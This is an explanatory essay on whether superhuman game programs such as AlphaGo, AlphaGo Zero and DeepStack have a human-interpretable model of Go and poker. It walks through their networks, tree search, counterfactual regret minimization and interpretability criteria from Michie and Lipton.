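# Do superhuman Go and poker programs have an interpretable model of their game?

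## What does it mean to say that a game program has no interpretable model?

DeepMind's AlphaGo is a computer program that plays Go, an East Asian board game. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, four games to one. DeepStack, a program from 2017, beat professional players at a two-player form of poker. Both depend on deep neural networks, large systems of simple arithmetic units whose settings come from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

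Critics say that superhuman game programs have no interpretable model of their game. The strongest version of this claim is that a program can beat every human and still contain nothing that would teach a person why one move is better than another. *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) comes close to this position. Its example is Fool's Mate, the shortest loss in chess, in which White makes two careless pawn moves and Black's queen gives checkmate. Chess players remember it because it teaches them that a distant piece can be a threat. Epstein thinks that Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and MuZero, a successor of AlphaGo that plays both chess and Go, could report only that better openings exist. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) ranks AlphaGo as "weak", the lowest grade on a scale that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in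 1988. The scale grades what a person can get out of a program besides its moves, not how well the program plays.

### The two games

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move. A connected group stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, and the whole group is removed when the opponent fills the last such point. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Both players can see the whole board, and nothing depends on chance. Go is difficult because there are so many possibilities. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, so there are up to 3^361 arrangements (about 10^172), and according to Epstein a player has about 250 moves to choose from. A stone's value often depends on fights that start much later elsewhere on the board.

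In heads-up Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards, which the other cannot see, and bet. Three shared cards are then dealt face up, followed by a fourth and a fifth, with a round of betting at each stage. A player who faces a bet can fold and lose the pot, match the bet, or raise it. Under no-limit rules, a player can bet as much as their whole stack of chips. If neither player folds, each makes the best five-card hand they can from their private cards and the shared cards, and the better hand wins. Plaat cites an estimate of 10^161 states for heads-up no-limit hold'em.

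Because poker hides cards, the reason for a bet lies partly in what the player would have done with other cards, whereas a Go player explaining a move can at least point to the board. Someone who bets heavily only with strong cards reveals them, so good players sometimes bet heavily with weak ones. Such a bluff works because the player makes the same bet with strong cards often enough to make calling risky. A readable account of good poker therefore has to describe how often a player should make each bet across many possible hands.

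### Networks, weights and self-play

A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁, …, xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function f, so that its output is

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

These outputs are the network's activations. The input layer holds a description of the position, such as where the stones are. The last layer of a policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and the last layer of a value network estimates how good the position is for a player. The layers in between combine the results of earlier layers into new features that nobody chose in advance. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every position. Both are unlabeled numbers.

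Training starts from small random weights. A procedure compares the network's output with a target and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this many millions of times. The targets can come from people. AlphaGo first trained on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games by human experts, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016). It then played 30 million more games against itself, and the results of those games replaced the human examples. DeepMind repeated the process several times before the match with Lee Sedol, so the program had in effect learned from 100 million games or more. Self-play also helps, Plaat explains, because the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the problems get harder as the learner improves. DeepStack's network learned from randomly generated games.

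These procedures don't reward a network for being understandable. They keep a weight if it helps predict the winner, whether or not it corresponds to anything a player could name.

### Four things that go by the name "model"

Epstein attributes the problem to how a program represents knowledge. In a symbolic representation, each item stands for something its designers can name. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program scored a position by adding up weighted features that he had devised, such as the mobility of the pieces. The program learned the weights, but Samuel knew which feature each weight applied to. A neural network is subsymbolic, which means that it learns its features from experience and they have no names. This contrast is real, but it does not settle whether a program has a model, because people use "model" to mean at least four different things.

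In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by reward, "model" usually means the rules a program uses to simulate moves, which give the next position for any position and move. Plaat counts the AlphaGo approach as model-based in this sense. AlphaGo's programmers supplied the rules of Go, and anyone who reads code can read them. But MuZero receives no rules. One of its networks learns to turn a string of internal numbers and a move into the next string of internal numbers, so even its model of the rules consists of unlabelled weights.

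The learned evaluation is a model too, since it predicts how the game will go. AlphaGo's value network produces one number for a Go position. DeepStack's network estimates the result in a poker situation for each private hand that a player might hold. Such estimates can be excellent without including any reasons. They also apply to only one set of rules. Lake and colleagues observe that human Go players can adapt what they know to innumerable variants of the game, because they think of a strategy as a response to the rules and begin to adjust it when the rules change. People would have to reprogram and retrain AlphaGo, which Lake and colleagues take as a sign that it does not understand Go as humans do. This is a persuasive argument about flexibility, but it is weaker evidence about whether anyone can interpret the program. DeepMind's later AlphaZero used a single design to learn Go, chess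 and shogi, though as three separate systems, and its weights were still unlabeled.

A network may also represent concepts internally. Epstein defines a fork in chess as a move that threatens at least two of the opponent's pieces at once, so that no single reply saves them all. A chess network that benefits from detecting forks could well contain a pattern of activations that appears when a fork is on the board. Epstein grants that MuZero might have such a "fork alert" among its learned features, but she expects that nobody would recognise it. This is a conjecture, which she did not base on examining a network. It also combines two claims, that the pattern exists and that people cannot identify it, and the second depends on the tools they use.

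The critics find that these programs lack a human-readable model, meaning an account of the game, in concepts or rules a person can follow, from which that person could predict the program's choices. A program can lack this even if it has every other kind of model. When AlphaGo plays a stone on the left side of the board, for example, it has applied the rules correctly in every line of play it simulated, and its value network has rated the resulting positions. Some of the activations behind those ratings may have tracked things that Go players have words for, but the output is still a point on the grid and some numbers. The claim that AlphaGo has no model of Go is therefore false if "model" means the rules or a way to evaluate positions, undecided if it means internal concepts, since someone would have to look for them, and true if it means a human-readable account.

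Programs without neural networks can also lack an interpretable model. In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program that played the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook perfectly. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) explains that Thompson had no complete set of rules for playing the ending, so he had the computer work backwards through all four million positions and store the best move for each in a table. The program had the rules of chess and a flawless evaluation but no concepts, and a student could get nothing from it except the next move.

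Michie went on to ask whether people could extract an understanding from such tables. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that A. J. Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight, for which Thompson had computed a complete database, and achieved only partial mastery. For two bishops against a queen, an ending with some hundred million positions, they sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly. One scholar and three anonymous grandmasters are thin evidence, and a table of perfect moves differs from a network that estimates. Still, Michie and Hayes-Michie wrote of "ultra-complex" domains, in which no effective human concepts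 exist and experts cannot construct any unaided. If parts of Go or poker are like that, a program may lack a readable model because no short one exists, a possibility that complaints about opaque programs tend to overlook.

### Michie's three criteria

Michie's interest was practical. He and Hayes-Michie had found that users of expert systems, the advisory programs of the 1980s, wanted explanations as well as answers, and they considered it dangerous to automate tasks such as air-traffic control with knowledge that people could not interpret. Michie's 1988 scale grades a learning program by how well it conveys what it has learned to people. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, restates the scale most exactly.

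A weak learner only has to perform better as it receives more data. For example, a network meets this criterion if it predicts the moves of Go professionals more accurately after training on ten million positions than after one million.

A strong learner must also express what it has learned in symbolic form. Muggleton and colleagues give a small example, a program in which p holds between X and Y if p1 holds between X and some Z and also between Z and Y, and p1 holds between two people if the first is the father or mother of the second. Given that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, a reader can work out that p holds between John and Harry. The program never uses the word "grandparent", but a reader can inspect every step and may notice that this is what p means.

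An ultra-strong learner must go further and teach its result to a person, whose performance then has to rise above what the person would have reached by studying the data alone. Muggleton and colleagues made this measurable. Let E be a set of examples, M(E) the symbolic program that a machine learns from them, and S a group of people. C(S, E) is the average accuracy on new cases of people who have briefly studied the examples, and C(S, M(E)) is the average accuracy of people who have briefly studied the learned program and no longer have it in front of them. Ultra-strong learning requires that

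C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E).

In their trial, participants failed to learn a logical relation from examples but applied it correctly after reading the definition that a learning program had produced. The relation was far simpler than any position in Go, but the same kind of comparison allows an experiment to refute the claim that a program can explain itself. Ai and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that machine-learned rules for a simple game can leave people worse off than learning without help. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes applying the same standard to machines that do research, by checking whether scientists taught by the machine can solve problems they could not solve before.

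Plaat's grade for AlphaGo is correct by these definitions, since AlphaGo does not express what it has learned in symbols. But the scale is cumulative. A program can reach the top grade only if it also produces a symbolic statement, so one that improved human play purely by example would remain "weak" however much its students gained. The grade therefore doesn't show whether people can learn from a program they cannot read. Plaat mentions that Go players study AlphaGo's games and try to learn from its unusual moves. For Go, Michie's test would compare players who received an account of the program's play with players who had only studied its games, and the second group might do rather well.

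### Transparency and explanation after the fact

Critics who call AlphaGo opaque may want to see how it works, or they may want it to give reasons. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes transparency, which is an understanding of how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which is useful information extracted from a model after training. A post hoc explanation may not show how the model works.

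Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Simulatability means that a person could work through every calculation from the input and weights in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it will settle on a single solution. Lipton wrote about supervised learning, where the data contain the right answers, but the first two notions apply to any trained network, including one trained by self-play. A deep Go network is not simulatable because it requires too much arithmetic. It comes slightly closer to being decomposable, because the stones on the board mean something to a player even though the weights do not. Deep Blue's evaluation, by contrast, was a weighted sum of some 8,000 terms. An engineer could say what each term measured, but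 nobody could keep the whole sum in mind. Lipton argues more generally that a simple type of model with enough terms can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

He also remarks that human beings are transparent in none of these ways. The process by which a person makes a decision may be distinct from the process by which they explain it. Michie and Hayes-Michie had reached a similar view from working with experts, who were confident that they could state their own rules but mostly could not. The more complex the skill, the more of it was intuitive and hard for them to put into words. A Go professional who comments on a game is giving a post hoc explanation, using words, sample variations and remembered games. Since Lee Sedol lacks this transparency too, it is fairer to criticize AlphaGo for being unable to teach a pupil as he can.

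An explanation of a program's play is easy to supply if nobody checks it. Lipton describes a system in which one network chooses actions and another, trained on human players' comments, turns the first network's internal state into verbal explanations of strategy. These explanations can sound right and have little to do with why the program acted, because the second network is trained to imitate what people say.

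Superhuman play also weakens the usual safeguard against this. In *Domain-Level Explainability*, a position paper written partly at the company Aleph Alpha, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) point out that most work on explanation assumes an expert who already understands the problem and can judge the right action. Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol overturned what professionals believed about Go, so no professional could have checked an explanation of it against their own judgement. Andrulis and colleagues also doubt that a simplified, readable substitute for the network would preserve the superhuman part of its strategy. People who can't judge an explanation themselves can still test it in one way, by using it to predict the program's next move.

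## How does AlphaGo choose a move, and what of that can a person read?

DeepMind published how AlphaGo chooses a move, and most of the steps are easy to follow. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil in October 2015. The version that beat Lee Sedol five months later had larger networks and learned its evaluations from a different set of games, but otherwise worked in much the same way.

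A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, and no program can follow every line of play to the end. AlphaGo's policy network narrows the search to a few moves, and its value network lets the search stop long before the end of the game.

### What the networks receive

Unlike its successor, AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used more than the raw board as input. Its policy network received each position as a stack of 48 planes, each a 19 by 19 grid of zeros and ones. Three planes marked the player's own stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points, and eight more showed how recently each stone had been played. Most of the others contained facts that DeepMind's code had calculated beforehand: the number of liberties of each group (the empty points next to it), the number of stones that a move would capture or put at risk, and the liberties that would remain after the move.

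Two input planes dealt with ladders. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group and the other extends it by a stone, so the chase runs diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge or a stone that decides the outcome. Human beginners learn early to read ladders, but AlphaGo's networks didn't have to, because a small separate search worked out whether a move at each point would win the ladder and gave them the answer as an input.

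These hand-made planes improved prediction slightly and play by more. The policy network correctly predicted the human expert's move in 57.0% of new positions with all the planes, and in 55.7% with only the stones and the recent moves. When Silver and colleagues ran AlphaGo's search with a policy network that lacked the hand-made planes, it won only 34% of its games against the standard version.

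The planes are the only place where named Go concepts entered the networks by design. A programmer can print the ladder plane and read it. The first layer then multiplies all 48 planes by its weights and adds them up. The names no longer apply to the resulting numbers, and it becomes very hard to trace how a ladder contributed to the choice of a move.

### Policies, values and rollouts

The policy network has 13 layers. Each unit in the first layer takes its input from a 5 by 5 patch of the board, and the units above it take theirs from 3 by 3 patches of the layer below, so information from wider and wider areas comes together. Let p(a | s) be the network's probability for move a in position s. DeepMind first trained the network on games from KGS, an online Go server, by players ranked 6 to 9 dan there. Each step shifted the weights σ in the direction that made the human's move more probable:

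Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂σ.

A copy of this network, with weights ρ, then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The update stayed the same except for a factor z, which is +1 if the player won the game and −1 if the player lost:

Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ.

Self-play training makes every move in a won game more probable, including the bad ones. Only the average over more than a million games separates good moves from bad, and the procedure never records why a move was good. The self-play network still won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained one and, without any search, 85% against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

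AlphaGo guided its search with the network trained on human games, even though the self-play network was stronger. The human-trained network gave better results in the search. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single best one. The probability AlphaGo gave a move before searching was therefore an estimate of how likely a strong human was to play it.

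The self-play network supplied the training data for the value network. DeepMind had first trained the value network on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a result, and the network memorized the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on others. When it was trained on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, the errors were 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on other positions. The network outputs a number v between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win), which corresponds to a win probability of (v + 1) / 2.

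AlphaGo also evaluated positions by rollouts, in which a much simpler policy quickly plays both sides to the end of the game and the program records who won. This policy takes two microseconds to choose a move, against three milliseconds for the policy network, but it is the part of AlphaGo that is worst at picking moves, agreeing with the human expert only 24.2% of the time. It is also the easiest part to read. It adds up weights for small patterns, such as a particular arrangement of stones and liberties around the candidate move, and an engineer can say which pattern each weight belongs to, as Samuel could with his checkers program.

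### How the search spends its effort

The search builds a tree rooted at the current position. For each move in the tree, it stores the policy network's probability for that move (the prior, P), the number of simulations that have passed through it (its visits), and the average evaluation of the positions those simulations reached (Q).

A simulation starts at the root and descends move by move until it leaves the tree. The program evaluates the position it has reached, giving equal weight to the value network and to the result of one rollout, and adds this evaluation to the average of every move on the path. Positions that come up often enough join the tree themselves. On the way down, the program always takes the move with the largest value of

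Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move),

where the total covers all moves from the same position and c is a constant. Q favors moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks with each visit.

Suppose that Q is a win probability between 0 and 1, that c is 1, and that the position has had 100 visits, so the square root of the visit count is 10. Move A has a prior of 0.60, 90 visits and an average of 0.52, so it scores 0.52 + 0.60 × 10 / 91, or about 0.586. Move B has a prior of 0.05, 9 visits and an average of 0.58, so it scores 0.58 + 0.05 × 10 / 10 = 0.63. The next simulation goes to B. If both averages stayed the same, B would get 29 simulations in a row before the search returned to A. In practice the averages change. If the opponent has a strong answer to B,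 further simulations are likely to find it, which lowers B's average and sends the search back to A.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. In the example that would still be A, because B's better average comes from only nine simulations and may be a fluke. The match version searched for longer whenever the most visited move was not the one with the highest average.

The search accounts for much of AlphaGo's strength. In DeepMind's internal tournament, the policy network alone had an Elo rating of 1,517, while the full program on a single machine had 2,890. On this scale, a 230-point lead corresponds to winning 79% of games. An explanation of AlphaGo's choice therefore has to include what the search added to the network's first guess.

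### What AlphaGo Zero changed

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the value v. Its input has 17 planes: the player's stones now and at the seven previous turns, the same for the opponent, and one plane for the color to move. The input no longer includes liberties or ladders. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list this among the differences from earlier versions, which had "a small number of hand-engineered features". AlphaGo Zero also has no rollouts, but its rule for selecting moves in the tree is almost the same as before.

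The larger change is in training, where the search acts as the network's teacher. In every position of a self-play game the program runs 1,600 simulations, and the share of visits that each move receives gives a set of improved probabilities π. Training then reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in predicting the winner z. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small (this c is a different constant from the one in the selection rule). A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. It learned ladders, which people learn as beginners, only late in training.

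These improvements made the program harder for a person to read. DeepMind removed the named inputs and the rollout policy with its labeled weights. The prior now estimates which move the search will favor, rather than which move a human would play. After three days of training, the network's first choice matched a human professional's move in 49.0% of positions. A network of the same design trained on human games matched in 54.3%, but AlphaGo Zero could defeat it after less than a day of training.

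AlphaGo Zero also relied less on tree search, and more on its network's weights, than earlier versions did. Without any search, its final network had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 that the version that beat Fan Hui had in the same tournament while searching on 176 graphics processors. A person could at least have looked up the lines of play behind the older program's decisions, but the newer network, used alone, chooses a move in a single pass and leaves no lines of play to look up. Researchers have had to examine the insides of such networks to find out whether they compute future moves internally.

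### What a person can read off

Go players now mostly use KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, which follows the design of AlphaGo Zero but trains its network to predict more than the winner. Together, the programs show a person the following information about a position.

| Output | Where it comes from | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Win probability | The average Q of a move after the search | The chance of winning after this move if the program plays both sides |
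| Move probabilities | The policy network, before any search | In AlphaGo, how likely a strong human is to play the move; in AlphaGo Zero and KataGo, how strongly the search is likely to favor it |
| Visit counts | The search | How much of its effort the search spent on the move |
| Expected continuation | The most visited path through the tree | The best play the search has found for both sides |
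| Expected score (KataGo) | An additional output of the network | The margin, in points, by which a player is likely to win |
| Ownership (KataGo) | An additional output for each of the 361 points | Which player is likely to control the point at the end |

AlphaGo's search is decomposable in Lipton's sense, because every number in the tree has a definition that a player can understand. For one move from an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues print the value network's estimate for each possible move, the separate averages from the value network and the rollouts, the policy network's probabilities, the share of simulations that each move received, and the predicted continuation. Fan Hui did not play the reply that AlphaGo predicted, but in his commentary after the game he said he preferred it. A professional could therefore learn from the output that he had missed a better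 move, but he had to supply his own reasons for preferring it.

The win probability is also easy to misread. A figure of 58% applies to a game in which AlphaGo, or something like it, plays both sides. A human who copies the move may do worse, because its value can depend on a difficult continuation twenty moves later. A reader also can't convert the win probability into points, because AlphaGo's training rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by fifty. In a safely won game, a move that loses ten points need not lower the win probability. KataGo also estimates the score, so a reader can see such losses.

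These outputs all rank moves and measure the differences between them, but they don't give a general reason for the ranking. How much this matters depends on the position. Suppose KataGo ranks a quiet move next to a Black group first, and the expected continuation shows the group running out of liberties eight moves later. A player who follows that line can see the reason for the move, because the line ends in a capture and players know what a capture is worth. But in an opening position, the continuation ends after a dozen moves with all the groups still alive and nothing settled. The program ranks the first move highest because the value network rates that final position at 0.54, and a player who wants to know why it isn't 0.50 can examine only the network's weights.

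Ownership predictions narrow the gap somewhat. If a move raises White's predicted share of the upper right corner and lowers it along the left side, the player can see where the program predicts gains and losses. A player can also experiment by moving a stone one point to the left, running the program again and comparing the evaluations. A strong player can use this to test an idea, for example that a move works only because a certain group is weak. But the player has to supply the idea, and the result holds only for that position. Books for human players give more general advice, such as not to push an opponent along the fourth line, which is often wrong in detail but applies to games that nobody has played yet.

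### Move 37

Professionals could not have judged AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol by what they then believed about Go, so the move is a good test of what these outputs contain. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, includes two accounts of the move from DeepMind researchers who worked on the project. David Silver, who was in Seoul, explained in a 2020 interview that the move was a shoulder hit. In a shoulder hit, a player places a stone diagonally above an opposing stone, on the side nearer the center, to press it toward the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which by conventional thinking leaves the opponent too much territory underneath. Some Go players thought the operator had misplaced the stone.

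AlphaGo's calculations put the chance of a player choosing the move at one in ten thousand, according to Google Arts & Culture. This is the best-known number about the move, and it comes from the policy network. If that network was trained as in the published design, the number estimates how likely a human would be to play the move. It confirms that the move was strange, which the commentators could already see, but it isn't evidence that the move was good. If anything, the low probability counted against the move in AlphaGo's search.

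The selection rule shows how little its prior helped move 37. The published constant is c = 5, and Q runs from −1 to +1. After 10,000 simulations have passed through the position, an untried move with a prior of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.05. After 99 visits to that move, its bonus would be down to 0.0005, while a conventional move with a prior of 0.4 and the same number of visits would have a bonus of 2. Move 37 can therefore have become the most visited move only if the positions that followed it kept scoring better, on average, than those after the moves a human would have chosen. The search is designed to let such scores outweigh the network's imitation of human players, as they did here.

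All a person could read from the program at that moment is roughly that strong players almost never play here, that Black wins more often after this move than after the alternatives, and how the game will probably continue. None of this explains why the fifth line was right in this position. Nor could a person use these numbers to predict whether AlphaGo would play another fifth-line shoulder hit in the next game, which is the kind of prediction a human-readable model would allow.

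When AlphaGo played move 37, even people who had built the program tried to explain it as any other spectator would, using their knowledge of Go and guesses about a plan. Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's developers, watched the game at DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the technology behind the program, was explaining the moves. Baker paused at move 37, tried to work out aloud why AlphaGo had chosen it, and said that he would not expect it in a human game. Many of those in the room could not explain it, and they spent the next hour or two "discussing and rationalizing what AlphaGo's plan was or could be". Lanctot wrote this about ten years later, and people who watch a live game do not have the whole search tree in front of them. But nothing in the published procedure corresponds to a plan except the expected continuation, which the program can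 revise after every move.

Silver says that the stone made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board and that this pattern won the game. He may be right, but one victory cannot establish it, since AlphaGo also won three other games in the match. Someone with access to the program could test part of the claim by having it play both sides many times from that position, with move 37 and with the best conventional move, and comparing the results. This would show how much the move was worth, but not whether the pattern was the cause, because the pattern is Silver's description and AlphaGo has no output to compare it with. Players had to work out for themselves when to play the move, which Silver says they now regard as reasonable and count as part of Go knowledge.

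## How does DeepStack choose a bet, and what of that can a person read?

AlphaGo can search from almost any Go position without knowing how the players got there, because nearly everything that matters is on the board. A poker program can't do this, because the best play also depends on which private cards each player is likely to hold, and the main evidence for that is how they have bet. In *Science AMA Series*, a public question-and-answer session about their poker program Libratus, Sandholm and Brown (2017) contrasted poker with a chess endgame, which a player can solve without knowing what happened earlier or what else could have happened. In poker, the best strategy for one situation depends on the best strategy for the whole game.

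*Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one player holds the second-strongest possible hand and the opponent holds the third-strongest. The first player's hand is worth a lot if they know this, but if they believe the opponent has the strongest hand, they may fold and lose chips. The cards are the same in both cases, so a value network like AlphaGo's would have no correct number to return.

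A program also can't treat the opponent's behavior as fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, if a program's calculations assume that the opponent chooses each option a third of the time, all its own choices come out equally good, and it may always play rock. An opponent who notices can then win every time by playing paper. The program is safe if it also chooses each option a third of the time. No opponent can beat this strategy on average, which makes it an equilibrium strategy. DeepStack is designed to approximate such a strategy for heads-up no-limit hold'em.

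### A bluff worked out

Suppose all five shared cards are on the table, the pot contains 100 chips, and one player can either check (bet nothing) or bet 100. Judging by the play so far, this player could hold any of 100 equally likely hands. Forty of them beat any hand the opponent might have, and the other 60 lose to any of them. The opponent can call a bet or fold but, to keep the example simple, can't raise.

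Let x be the share of bluffs among the hands that the bettor bets. A call wins 200 chips (the pot and the bet) against a bluff and loses 100 against a strong hand, so the caller does equally well by calling and by folding when

200x − 100(1 − x) = 0, which gives x = 1/3.

The bettor should therefore bet all 40 strong hands and bluff with 20 of the 60 weak ones. With more bluffs than that, the caller would profit by always calling. With fewer, the caller would always fold, and the strong hands would never win more than the pot.

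Now let f be the probability that the caller folds. A bluff wins the pot of 100 if the caller folds and loses 100 if the caller calls, while checking a weak hand wins nothing. Bluffing and checking are equally good when

100f − 100(1 − f) = 0, which gives f = 1/2.

For a pot P and a bet B, the same reasoning gives a bluffing share of B / (P + 2B) and a folding probability of B / (P + B). A bet of half the pot should therefore be a bluff a quarter of the time, and the opponent should fold to it a third of the time. The calculation doesn't involve nerve or deceit, and in Communications of the ACM, Sandholm calls bluffing "a mathematical phenomenon" that emerges in the output of these algorithms.

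Calling with this hand is worth exactly as much as folding it, so comparing the two values doesn't explain why the caller called. The caller's strategy is to call half the time, because folding more often than that would make every bluff profitable. On any given occasion, the caller chooses between calling and folding by a random draw.

When calling and folding would otherwise be worth the same, the caller's own cards sometimes make one better. Suppose the caller holds a card that the bettor would need for four of the 40 strong hands and for none of the bluffs. The bettor can then have only 36 strong hands, so 20 of the 56 possible betting hands are bluffs, or 35.7%. If the bettor's strategy stays the same, a call is now worth about seven chips more than a fold. A person can understand this reason and use it again, but finding it requires looking at all the hands the bettor could have.

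### Ranges and re-solving

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that does this kind of calculation anew every time it has to act. The program's strategy gives a probability for each action with each private hand it could hold, including the hands it doesn't have. There are 1,326 possible two-card private hands, and the program's range is the probability of each, given its actions so far.

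DeepStack updates its own range by Bayes' rule. In the example, each of the bettor's 100 hands has a probability of 1/100 before the bet. The bettor always bets the strong hands and bets each weak hand a third of the time. After the bet, each strong hand has a probability of 1/60 and each weak hand 1/180, so the strong hands make up two thirds of the range.

After acting, DeepStack discards its strategy but keeps its own range and a list of counterfactual values, one for each hand the opponent might hold. Each value is roughly what the opponent could expect to win by reaching this point with that hand. At its next decision, DeepStack computes a new strategy for the rest of the game, which must not let the opponent expect to win more with any hand than its stored value. To enforce this limit, the program solves a slightly altered game in which the opponent, for each hand, can either accept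 the stored value or play on. The opponent would play on with any hand that the new strategy allowed to exceed its stored value.

Moravčík and colleagues prove that with accurate values this procedure, which they call continual re-solving, never makes the strategy easier to beat. It also means that DeepStack doesn't need a theory of how its opponent plays. The opponent's bets leave the stored values unchanged, and the calculation itself reconstructs a suitable range for the opponent. (To save time, DeepStack starts the first calculation of each betting round from an estimate of that range.)

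DeepStack's solving method is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which plays both sides and adjusts their strategies over many iterations. For every hand and action, it calculates the regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the current strategy did. It adds up each action's regret across iterations and chooses among the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals.

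Suppose the bettor in the example starts by betting all 60 weak hands, while the caller calls half the time. Bluffs make up 60% of the bets, so a call is worth 200 × 0.6 − 100 × 0.4 = 80 chips, a fold is worth nothing, and calling half the time is worth 40. Leaving aside the weights for how often each situation arises, the regret is +40 for calling and −40 for folding, so in the next iteration the caller calls every time. Each bluff now loses 100 chips, so the bettor's regrets shift toward checking the weak hands. Both sides keep overshooting, but their average strategies approach a balance in which one third of bets are bluffs and the caller folds half the time. DeepStack runs 1,000 iterations for most decisions and 2,000 after the last card, and it leaves the early ones out of the average. It then picks an action at random, using the average strategy's probabilities for the hand it holds.

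### The network that replaces the rest of the game

After the first two private cards are dealt, the remaining game is far too large for DeepStack to solve in full, so it uses two shortcuts. It considers only a few actions at each point: fold, call, two or three sizes of bet, and a bet of all its chips. Early in a hand, it also calculates only to the end of the current betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the value of everything after that. With these shortcuts, the calculation covers about 10 million decision points and takes less than five seconds on one graphics card.

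The flop, the turn and the river are the betting rounds that begin with the third, fourth and fifth shared cards. One network estimates values after the flop cards and another after the turn card, and a small auxiliary network speeds up the earliest decisions. All the estimates are for the moment just after a new card appears, before anyone bets in that round.

The turn network takes as input the pot, as a fraction of the players' chips, and a range for each player. To describe the ranges, DeepStack sorts the private hands into 1,000 clusters based on the public cards, grouping hands with similar prospects of becoming strong or weak. It gives the network the total probability of each cluster for each player, which with the pot makes 2,001 input numbers. The network has seven hidden layers of 500 units, with every unit connected to all the units in the layer before. It outputs a counterfactual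 value for each cluster and each player, as a fraction of the pot, and DeepStack converts these back into values for individual hands. A final step adjusts the values so that one player's expected gain equals the other's loss. A network of this shape has about 3.5 million weights.

DeepStack's developers produced the training data by solving 10 million random turn situations with CFR, which took more than 175 years of processor time on 6,144 cores. They generated the pot, the public cards and the ranges at random. To make a range, their program sorted the hands by strength, split them into a weaker and a stronger half, divided the probability between the halves at random, and repeated this within each half. Many of these ranges would never occur in sensible play, but CFR can pass through strange ranges on the way to a solution, and the network has to evaluate them too. For the flop network,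 they solved one million situations, using the finished turn network to estimate the values after the turn card.

The network learned to predict what CFR would compute, so its output contains no more of the reasons for a bet than CFR's does. Moravčík and colleagues call the network DeepStack's intuition, though networks affect decisions on the turn and river only through values stored from earlier decisions. On the turn, DeepStack solves the rest of the hand to the end, using clusters for play on the river. On the river, it solves what remains without any clusters or network.

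There is a mathematical guarantee for the method. If the network's errors are smaller than ε and CFR runs for T iterations, an opponent who plays perfectly against DeepStack can gain less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

over what equilibrium play would allow, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. The guarantee assumes that DeepStack considers all possible bets, so it does not apply to the version that played people, which considered only a few.

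### How well it played

Thirty-three professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack in November and December 2016. Researchers measure the margin in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. DeepStack won by 492, with a 95% interval of ±220, or by an estimated 486 ± 40 after a statistical correction for luck. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750. Eleven professionals finished the 3,000 hands asked of them, and DeepStack beat ten of these by a statistically significant margin. The best of the eleven, Martin Sturc, lost by an estimated 70 ± 119, which is compatible with a draw.

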